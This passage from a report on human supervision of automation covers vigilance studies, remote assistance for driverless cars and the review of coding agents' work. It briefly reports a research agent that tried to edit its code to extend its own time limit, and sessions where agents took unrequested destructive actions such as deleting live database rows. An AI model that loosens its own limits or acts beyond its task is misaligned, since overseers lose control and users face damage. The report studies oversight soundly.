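Planting errors can also make people better at finding real ones, because it makes errors less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked people to find a T among many Ls when a T seldom appeared. Some people also got occasional "probe" trials, which contained a known target and were followed by feedback on whether they had answered correctly. People who got probes missed fewer of the rare targets. When the targets were T and O, people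 improved most on whichever appeared more often in the probes. Eye tracking showed that people's eyes went more readily to shapes like the ones in the probes, but that people didn't inspect more letters or become readier to say a target was present.

Planted errors could help at the accounts desk. If one real output in 200 is wrong, adding nine or ten planted errors to every 200 outputs raises the error rate the clerk sees to about one in 20, and gives her about 5% more to check. But a clerk who keeps finding planted duplicate invoices will get better at spotting duplicates, and may not get any better at spotting a forged bank account number. The desk also can't plant kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

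*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises earlier tests by Wolfe's group of ways to help people find rare targets. Making people answer more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes a deceptive method, in which experimenters told people that some of their correct "nothing there" answers had been misses. This too can improve detection, by making people think targets are more common than they are. If a manager tried it on staff, they would probably stop believing the feedback once they found out.

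Bainbridge advised against making automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Varying the automation's reliability did improve monitoring in the 1993 flight experiment, but firms would not buy a program that worked this way. Planted errors avoid most of the loss of trust if the supervisor knows that the firm adds them and is told afterwards which errors were planted.

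Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation had not announced and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias led them to follow fewer wrong instructions but not to miss fewer events. The review of complacency and bias, however, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Both findings can be true if training reduces one kind of error without preventing the other, since it is easier to teach people to question a recommendation than to notice that one is missing.

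Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer deals with recommendations more directly. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar designs with 199 people. People accepted wrong AI advice less often with these designs than when they were shown an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. Deciding first also takes time, so a supervisor could do it for large payments but could hardly do it for every invoice.

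Better alerts tell people about failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, so nobody has to watch for them. Bainbridge wanted "alarms on alarms" if necessary, and thought automatic systems should fail obviously. She also warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse people. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found a similar problem in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians, who became about 30% less likely to accept a computer reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Replacing five alerts with one is therefore more useful than adding a sixth. Good alerts also have a drawback, since Skitka's students stopped looking at the gauges when they had them.

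Breaks are better supported by evidence than most remedies, at least for tasks that only involve watching. Mackworth's watchers kept up their early performance when they alternated half an hour at the dial with half an hour of rest. Based on earlier research, Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who supervise agents take breaks and rotate between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Unlike rest, rotation to unfamiliar processes requires people to learn what normal looks like for each one.

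Going back to manual work for a while also helps people monitor automation. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) repeated the flight simulation and, partway through, had some participants do the automated monitoring task by hand for ten minutes. Until then, everyone had been poor at catching the automation's failures. Afterwards, these participants caught significantly more of them than people whose task had stayed automated. The experiment lasted only three half-hour sessions, so it shows that a spell of manual work can restore attention, but it doesn't show whether manual work preserves a skill over years.

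Bainbridge had suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift to maintain their skills, or use a simulator where that was impractical. For the accounts clerk, booking invoices herself for half an hour a day would take about 6% of her working time. This practice takes the same amount of time however rarely her programs fail. She needs it most when they hardly ever fail, but that is also when her employer will find it hardest to see why she is doing work the programs could do.

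## Remote supervision of driverless cars and delivery drones

Driverless taxis and trucks still depend on people in offices, sometimes thousands of miles from the road. When a car encounters something its software can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send one of them a request for advice, which the industry calls remote assistance. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies about the practice, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from their replies.

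Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likens the remote assistants at Aurora, a self-driving truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers. An aircraft dispatcher follows one flight from start to finish, whereas a Waymo agent answers one question, typically within seconds, and then returns to a pool to take the next question, which can come from any car.

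### One request for help

Suppose a removal van blocks a Waymo car's lane. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the car sends a request, and software assigns it to an available human agent certified for that kind of question. The agent looks at the scene through the car's cameras and might suggest a path around the van. Meanwhile, the car keeps working on the problem, and Waymo reports that in the vast majority of cases the car finds the answer before the agent replies. If the advice arrives in time, the car compares it with what its sensors detect, then follows it immediately, follows it later or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

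Waymo's cars ask human agents for help even when they could confidently proceed without it. Asking this readily shortens the wait when a car does need help, but a human agent may spend time on a question that no longer matters. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* recommended the same approach for software agents that can withdraw a question.

Nobody watches a Waymo car for most of a trip, so people are out of the loop by the definitions used here. Waymo's description of a car that keeps making its own decisions doesn't fit every case, because a request can put an agent in the loop. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explains that a car at a traffic light without power may ask an agent to confirm that it can cross, and then waits for the answer.

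Agents who only answer requests avoid the long, uneventful watch that made Mackworth's observers less attentive. However, the car must then detect when it needs help, and it will not request help if it interprets a scene wrongly but with high confidence.

### Advice and remote driving

A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or a new goal while the vehicle drives itself. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote this distinction into its rules in April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

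The distinction matters because of communication delay, as it did for undersea vehicles. A car at 30 mph travels about four metres during a 300-millisecond delay, but a car that drives itself can brake for a pedestrian without waiting for a remote operator.

Six of the seven companies say their assistants do not drive the cars. Tesla's do in rare cases, after every other kind of help has failed. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. At that speed it covers about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for staff or the emergency services to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of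 the lane. In February 2026 Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

Advice can still cause an accident if the car follows it. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would refuse unsafe suggestions, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information. The car's check works best against hazards it can recognise, such as the cyclist in the video. If the car can't tell whether a rule applies and asks an agent, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

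### When no help comes

If the connection fails or nobody replies, the vehicle is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over and stopping. An Aurora truck would leave the freeway if it could do so safely. A Waymo car can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to stop. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop, and the company may send someone out if its agents can't solve the problem remotely.

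This makes a late answer far less dangerous than it would be with remote driving. But the car may not be able to reach the kerb, and a stop that is safe for its passengers can block a bus or an ambulance. A car waiting for a reply may also stay where it is, as some of Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when requests arrived faster than agents could answer them.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tries to prevent such a backlog by monitoring how busy its assistants are. If they become too busy, it can bring in more staff, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers. The last option corresponds to reducing the number of processes in the queue model when the supervisor runs short of time.

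### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) gave the first public figures for the size of its operation. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week.

Dividing Waymo's 3,000 cars by its 70 agents gives about 43 cars per agent. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* calculated roughly 41 and cited it as support for Waymo's claim that software does nearly all the driving. But some of the 3,000 cars are always charging, being cleaned or waiting for passengers, and these need little or no help with traffic. On the day it published both numbers, Waymo told Markey that its operator-to-vehicle ratios were confidential, so 43 is probably not the ratio it uses to plan staffing.

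Miles driven are a better starting point. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Dividing four million miles a week by those hours gives about 340 miles per agent-hour. At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, that equals 17 moving cars per agent. The figure would be 23 cars at 15 mph and 14 at 25 mph.

Seventeen is also an average over the whole week. If twice the average number of cars are moving on a Saturday evening and 70 agents are still on duty, each has 34. The 70 also include the event response team, which deals with collisions and talks to the police. Waymo doesn't give the team's size, but all of it works in the United States, as does about half of the workforce. If every agent in the United States belonged to the team, only about 35 people would be left to answer routine questions, and each would have a weekly average of 34 moving cars.

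These figures rule out the idea that people secretly drive Waymo's cars remotely, because nobody can steer 17 cars at once. They don't show how often the cars need help. If a request takes an agent 30 seconds, the same staffing would fit any of the following workloads.

| Requests per agent-hour | Miles between requests | Share of the hour the agent is busy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28 | 10% |
| 42 | 8 | 35% |
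| 84 | 4 | 70% |

In the first row, Waymo has plenty of spare staff and could add many more cars. In the last row, its agents are already at the 70% limit that some researchers suggest. An outsider who knows only the size of the fleet and the number of agents can't tell which case is true.

Waymo has grown since February. Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Scales Toward 1 Million Weekly Rides After California Approval For Expansion* (2026) reported 500,000 paid rides a week in August, and The Straits Times' *Waymo’s driverless ride-share cars to start offering services in Singapore in 2028* reported that by September the company was operating in 15 American cities, up from six. Waymo may also have hired more agents, but neither report gives a new count, and Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, notes that the company keeps its exact fleet sizes secret. If the number of agents stayed at 70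 and miles rose in line with rides, each agent-hour would cover about 425 miles, or 21 moving cars.

### What the companies told Markey

The main finding of *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, was that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its assistants step in. The report argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and that the public needs the figure to judge the risk.

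The companies gave different reasons for withholding this data. Waymo called it a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also argued that the number of requests means little, since the cars resolve most of them alone, and said that requests per mile had fallen materially over time. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, wrote that companies don't measure this data in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Aurora said only that the frequency varies. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter.

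Waymo has a point about the raw number of requests, because a cautious car that sends them often but usually resolves them itself may be safer than one that seldom sends them. This is a good reason to publish how the requests ended as well as how many there were, but it doesn't justify withholding both. Commercial harm is harder for an outsider to assess, although Waymo chose to release its count of long stops during the power cut while continuing to claim confidentiality for the same data elsewhere.

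Motional came closest to describing its workload. About 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, and about 6% did by March 2026. The company presents this as progress, and it may be, but the percentages don't show whether remote interactions became less frequent overall. For example, if there were 100 interactions per thousand miles in 2022, about ten didn't involve such obstacles. The total would have fallen to about 11 if those other interactions stayed at ten, but they would have risen to 94 if the total stayed at 100.

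The companies disclosed more about communication delay. The table gives the one-way delays that Markey's office collected, in milliseconds. A dash means that its report lists no figure.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 | – |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back | – |
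| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office treats this spread as a serious risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established an equivalent limit for remote assistance. Its criticism therefore applies most clearly to Tesla, which allows some remote driving and gave no figure.

When a remote agent gives a car advice, the time the agent takes to understand the scene matters much more than the transmission delay. Using Waymo's Philippine centres instead of its American ones adds about a fifth of a second to a round trip, while the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Waymo didn't say how many seconds, or how long the slowest answers take. Those figures would be more useful than the transmission delay for judging the risk, since an average of a few seconds could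 include some waits of several minutes.

Markey also objected that Waymo's overseas agents, about half of its workforce, need only a driving licence from the country where they work. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks for its American team. The California DMV accepts foreign licences.

May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks away from the desk. Waymo tracks both the accuracy and speed of its agents' answers, which is sensible because a quick answer may just be a rushed one. Its team leads also review a sample of past requests. None of the letters gives an error rate for the agents.

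### How regulators limit the ratio

China directly limited the number of cars per supervisor. According to the website Human Progress, its regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars, partly for safety and partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, and have since loosened the requirement. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for 30 cars per assistant.

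The Chinese rule of three cars per agent is comparable to Waymo's estimated 17 moving cars per agent, not to the figure of 43, which includes cars that aren't moving. If its cars averaged 20 mph, Waymo had about 1,190 moving at any time in February, and a one-to-three rule would have required about 400 agents instead of 70. A fixed ratio is easy to inspect, but it requires the same staffing for a car that needs help every mile as for one that needs it every thousand miles. It also gives a company little reason to make its cars need help less often, since the company still couldn't reduce its staff.

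California's new rules require remote assistants to be trained and able to immobilise a car. Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, with somebody who knows the vehicle's situation. The Assembly's overview mentions no limit on cars per assistant. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says the department can restrict a company's fleet size when public safety requires it, so it could respond to overloaded staff without setting a ratio of cars to assistants in advance.

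A response-time rule adapts better than a ratio of staff to cars, because a company whose cars send more requests for help must hire more people to meet the time limit. However, the 30-second limit covers calls from police and firefighters, not requests from the cars.

American rules for small drones started with an even stricter ratio than China's. Since 2016, remote pilots have had to fly only one drone at a time and keep it in sight, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes an exception. Delivery companies therefore needed individual approvals to fly drones out of the pilot's sight or have one person supervise several. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for flights beyond visual line of sight. The drones would largely fly themselves, while a flight coordinator monitored them and could step in, and an operations supervisor would have overall responsibility. A company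 with a delivery permit could have up to 100 drones active, and a larger operation would need a certificate and receive closer oversight. The limit applies to the whole company, so it doesn't show how many drones one coordinator can safely supervise.

Experience with cars is only a partial guide to how many drones one coordinator can supervise. A drone can't pull over, and its battery limits how long it can wait for a decision. Suppose a sudden wind makes ten drones request help at once, each decision takes a minute, and each drone has five minutes of reserve power. One coordinator would reach only five of them in time. The other five would have to choose their own landing places, and a drone that can do this reliably needs the coordinator less.

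### Calls per mile

Outsiders could judge the span of supervision much better if companies published the number of calls per mile, broken down by type and outcome. The type matters because checking whether a passenger has left the car may take five seconds, while a collision can occupy an agent for an hour. Combined with the time per call, these counts would show how busy the agents are. The outcome would show whether the car solved the problem before the agent answered, followed the advice, rejected it or stopped, and whether the agent's answer later proved wrong. Companies would also have to report the busiest hours separately, since a weekly average hides the moments when many cars call at once.

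California's new reports will supply only part of this information. Companies must report each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it. A car that blocks a junction for five minutes until an agent answers, and then drives on, doesn't count. Most of the long stops in the San Francisco power cut ended that way.

Even a complete record of calls would omit the cases where a car continued without calling for help when it should have. To detect these, a regulator would need to compare the call rate with crashes, traffic violations and a sample of ordinary driving in which the car did not call.

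## Supervision of software agents at work

Programmers who supervise AI agents can usually keep an agent's work out of the real product until somebody has looked at it. People who answer questions from driverless cars don't have this advantage, because a car's mistakes happen on the road. Software teams set up this review process for human colleagues long before agents could write code. The process also leaves detailed records, so much of the evidence on how people supervise agents at work comes from programming.

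### From task to merge

A programmer at a firm that makes booking software might ask one coding agent to fix a fault in the calendar, a second to add a payment method and a third to speed up the search page. She tells each agent what the result should do and sets its permissions. For example, an agent may read the whole project and run the tests, but it may not open the customer database or send anything outside the firm. Each agent works on a separate copy of the code, called a branch, so its mistakes affect nobody else.

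An agent records its work in commits, bundles of related edits that the programmer can undo together. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, a proposal to add its changes to the firm's main code. Automatic tests run on the proposal. The programmer reads the changes and sends back anything that looks wrong, and a colleague often reads them too. If they are satisfied, one of them merges the changes into the main code, and customers get them in a later release.

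*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes sync from async agents. A developer watches a sync agent as it works and approves the changes it proposes. An async agent takes a whole task, works on it alone and notifies the developer when a pull request is ready. Many products can work either way.

Both sync and async agents need the programmer's approval, but for different actions. A sync agent may wait for her approval before every command, while an async agent may run hundreds of commands without asking and still need her approval to merge. She can supervise several async agents at once because each needs her mainly at the start and the end. But each leaves her a larger piece of work to review, and several may finish at the same time.

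### Approving each command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was originally set to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led to "approval fatigue". Many users turned the requests off.

In early 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people's habits change as they gain experience with agents. It covered millions of interactions, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. All the figures come from Anthropic and describe its own product. As Blockchain News summarises them, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

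CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reproduces Anthropic's summary that experienced users stop reviewing each action and intervene only when needed. That would be a move from in the loop to on the loop. The figures clearly show people giving up approvals, but they are weaker evidence that people monitor the agent instead. People who have to approve every command can refuse a bad one, so they have less reason to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise when approvals stop, even if people paid no more attention than before. A user who watched for an hour and saw nothing wrong would also leave the same record as one who was away.

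Something other than trust may explain some of the change. In the study, which the Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic cautions that manual approval was the default, so users may have been adjusting the product to their taste. People who use a coding agent 750 times may also have been more willing from the start to let it work without approving each action. Even so, more than half of their sessions did not use full automatic approval.

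Usage logs can show what millions of people clicked, but not what they read. To test whether people read permission requests, Anthropic ran an experiment, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that judges each command before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

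Testers refused only six commands that the automated check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. This is a poor result for approval as people ordinarily give it, though the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since agents that need fewer approvals can do more work.

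People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve a larger piece of work. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% isn't by itself proof of carelessness. But a programmer can tell from a plan whether the agent has misunderstood the task, which is hard to see in one command out of 200. A firm that wants to use its programmers' judgement should probably ask them to review plans and finished changes, and have a program check the commands.

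Anthropic has since taken a similar approach, making the automated check the default in August 2026 for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The check blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own working environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

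The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An unrequested action with serious consequences, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own settings, and the flagged sessions weren't a random sample, so the difference may partly reflect who used each setting and for what.

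### Review at a company that doubled its output

When people stop checking individual commands, reviewing pull requests becomes the main human check, and agents can produce pull requests much faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this at a mid-sized software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The average active developer's monthly output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

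Developers don't seem to have cut the same work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. AI probably doesn't account for the whole doubling, however. After allowing for anything that affected all developers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. Two other methods gave an average effect of only 14% to 18% from starting to use AI, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

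He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound because conditions were very favourable. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and spending on Claude Code alone rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. It also had many new projects, where adopting AI raised output by about 44%. In code from before 2022 the gain was about 12%, which could have been due to chance, so a bank with 30-year-old software is unlikely to double its output.

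The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The table converts the study's percentages into counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| What happened to the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
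| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but about four fifths of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approving about twice as many without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed increased ninefold. AI reviewers filled the gap, and the share of pull requests they examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

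The code tripled while the number of changes each reviewer discussed stayed at three a month, probably because that was about as many as people had time for. The number of changes worth discussing is unlikely to have stayed the same as the code grew. A silent approval may still follow a careful reading, since a good change needs no comment.

The company's records show no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. These measures miss outages, undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. Less human review could also delay the discovery of faults, which would make the first few months look better than they were.

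Human review has also declined in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. The share of pull requests formally reviewed by another person was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for work with traces of AI than for other work. For developers the paper classes as "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the share fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so agents explain at most part of the low rate. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of work, including work with no trace of AI.

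Developers now use AI to assist code review as well as to replace it. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. A quarter used it to decide which changes deserved their attention, and 14% had agents that assigned reviews to other agents. Ranking changes with AI saves time only if the ranking is good, because a developer may never look at a dangerous change that the AI ranks last.

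In the same survey, 89% reported checking whether AI-written review comments were valid. Survey answers can show that people consider this part of their job, but not how well they do it. Anthropic's testers had to answer each request, yet they approved about six out of seven dangerous commands.

### How much of the gap is due to review

The company's experience suggests that human review limits what agents can deliver. Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured output at several stages, which provides a way to estimate by how much. They compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting autocomplete, sync agents and async agents together raised commits by about 180%, but releases by only 30%.

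Those two figures cover different sets of tools. The 180% includes commits by async agents, but the 30% excludes them because they can't release software themselves. Without async agents, the increase in commits is about 140%. The figures for sync agents alone give a cleaner comparison.

| Stage | Increase after adopting sync agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
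| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

Much of the gain disappears before colleagues see the work. Developers made 8.4 times as many line changes but only 2.09 times as many commits. This may be partly because agents write longer code than people do and partly because developers check and discard some of it. The multiple then falls to 1.65 for pull requests and 1.20 for releases.

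Demirer and colleagues count a pull request when somebody opens it, so review by coworkers can explain only the last of these losses. Review explains at most that quarter, because the same stage also includes final testing, merging and deciding whether the product is ready. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output. A team that releases a new version every month may put twice as many improvements into each one without releasing more often.

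Review matters more in the economic model that the researchers fitted to their autocomplete results. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work, and neither can easily replace the other. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and people do the same amount of work as before, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

In the model by Demirer and colleagues, doubling the earlier output gives 1.43, and raising it without limit gives only 1.59, because people can't make use of the rest. They call the model highly stylised and offer its numbers as suggestive. The model also holds human work fixed, whereas the company in He's study added reviewers, let AI do much of the reviewing and merged the code. Human review therefore limits output only as long as a firm insists on it, and a firm that drops the requirement will see its output figures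 improve at once.

More software doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues found that new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps did not increase. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Faster code review would not get more people to use them. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer advises firms to move people and money towards the late stages of development, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software.

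These counts leave out some of the extra supervision, which falls on people other than the person who saves time by starting an agent. Scientific American describes engineers who end up helping co-workers finish software those co-workers started with AI, and open-source projects whose core developers lose time to poor AI-written submissions.

### What tests can take over

Automatic tests let a programmer supervise far more work than she could read. A test runs part of a program on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. Translating an existing program into another programming language is the ideal job for this, because the old program's tests already define much of what the new one must do. One engineer could have dozens of agents translate a piece each, send back every piece that fails and read mainly the failures. Much of the checking would be the work of the people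 who wrote the tests over many years, even though she would appear to have supervised the whole job alone.

New features don't come with such tests. If an agent misunderstands what customers want and then writes both the feature and its tests, the tests will pass. The programmer has to check that the tests match what customers want, which may take less time than reading all the code but requires her to know what that is.

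A numerical score can serve the same purpose as tests. Anthropic reports that the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight to improve a measured result and has pull requests ready to review by morning. Reviewers can easily reject a change that lowers the score, but it is harder for them to catch one that raises it for a bad reason.

### Right answers by the wrong method

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, give an example of this from a computational biology laboratory where they did fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society. The laboratory tests how well agents such as Claude Code do ordinary scientific tasks. In one task, an agent was asked to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those averages. It produced a tidy file, and its numbers were close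 enough to the correct ones to pass.

When the scientists went through the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. Suppose four flies move at 6, 10, 11 and 17 millimetres per second. Their average is 11, so an agent that looks only at the third fly gets the right answer. With four other flies, it would probably be wrong. Checking the result against a known answer could not reveal this mistake in the method, and real research has no known answer to check against.

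The scientists found the error by auditing, which means reconstructing what an agent did after it has finished. Auditing can be slow even for trivial work. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The record was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. A supervisor with several agents can audit only a sample of their work, and she cannot rely on the agents' own accounts for the rest.

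Supervisors who monitor an agent while it works can still prevent damage, but they have even less time to read. Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing them a few telling signs instead of everything. The laboratory's lead researcher had such a sign for a task in which an agent classified whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has already gone wrong with the data.

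The plot takes seconds to read, but it doesn't show every error. Some programming languages number the first frame of a video 0 and others number it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this puts every label one frame off. The lines still alternate, the code runs without an error and the graph looks plausible. The laboratory could catch the mistake by labeling a few frames by hand and comparing those labels with the agent's.

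The laboratory's team runs its agents under set conditions and examines the results afterwards, rather than watching them continuously. The plot therefore shows what a live monitor could look for, but not how well people monitor agents live.

Steering happens before the agent starts. The supervisor can limit which files the agent may open, set a budget, correct its plan or break the job into smaller steps. A limit helps only if the agent can't change it. When the company Sakana AI tested a research agent whose experiments had a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. With instructions, the supervisor has to foresee the mistake. The biologists could have told their agent to calculate a separate average for every fly, but only if it had occurred to them that the agent might do something else.

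Fieldwork in one laboratory can show why a log or a test would miss such mistakes, but not how often agents make them. Passi and Singh conclude that the companies that build and deploy agents must share responsibility for oversight, because a pause button doesn't help much if the person supervising can't tell when to use it.

Offices outside software and science have fewer of these tools. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply elsewhere, because software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI. The accounts desk already holds payments until the clerk releases them, much as a pull request holds code. But it probably has no tests that would flag a laptop repair booked as furniture. There may be no written instructions for booking one either, if the clerk has always known how.

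## Cases in which supervision failed or held

Accident investigators can often establish what a supervisor could see, how long she had to act and what she had the authority to do. They examine few cases, mostly ones that ended badly, but they can show where supervision of the process failed.

### A wrong answer to a call

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, who was in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus without crashing while the stop arms were still out.

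These facts come from a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had already stopped, as the law required, and the wrong answer set it moving again. The account doesn't include what the agent saw or how long the reply took. It was daylight and the weather was clear. There was no need to hurry, because the car could have stayed where it was until the bus left.

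The agent couldn't drive the car, but in practice whether it moved depended on the agent's answer. A smaller span would have helped only if the agent was rushing to reach the next question, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that. An automatic limit looks more promising. Waymo could have its cars stay put near any stationary school bus unless two agents separately agree that the bus's signals are off. If agents wrongly answered no once in 1,000 times, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong once in a million times. But if half of the mistakes came from a poor camera view that both agents shared, the rate would be about one in 2,000. Passengers would wait perhaps a minute longer, which seems worthwhile when children are crossing.

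Waymo's cars also illegally passed stopped school buses in incidents that may not have involved agents. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) says Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software. The wrong answer in Austin came a month later, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that the NTSB later investigated another passing there on 25 March.

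### Too many calls at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent first. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). This time the cars sent requests faster than agents answered them.

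The timeline below combines Waymo's filing to the state regulator with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), for which the agency gathered records from the city's emergency services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark traffic lights |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation that caused the power cut and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
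| About 5:00 pm | Requests from cars rise well above the usual number |
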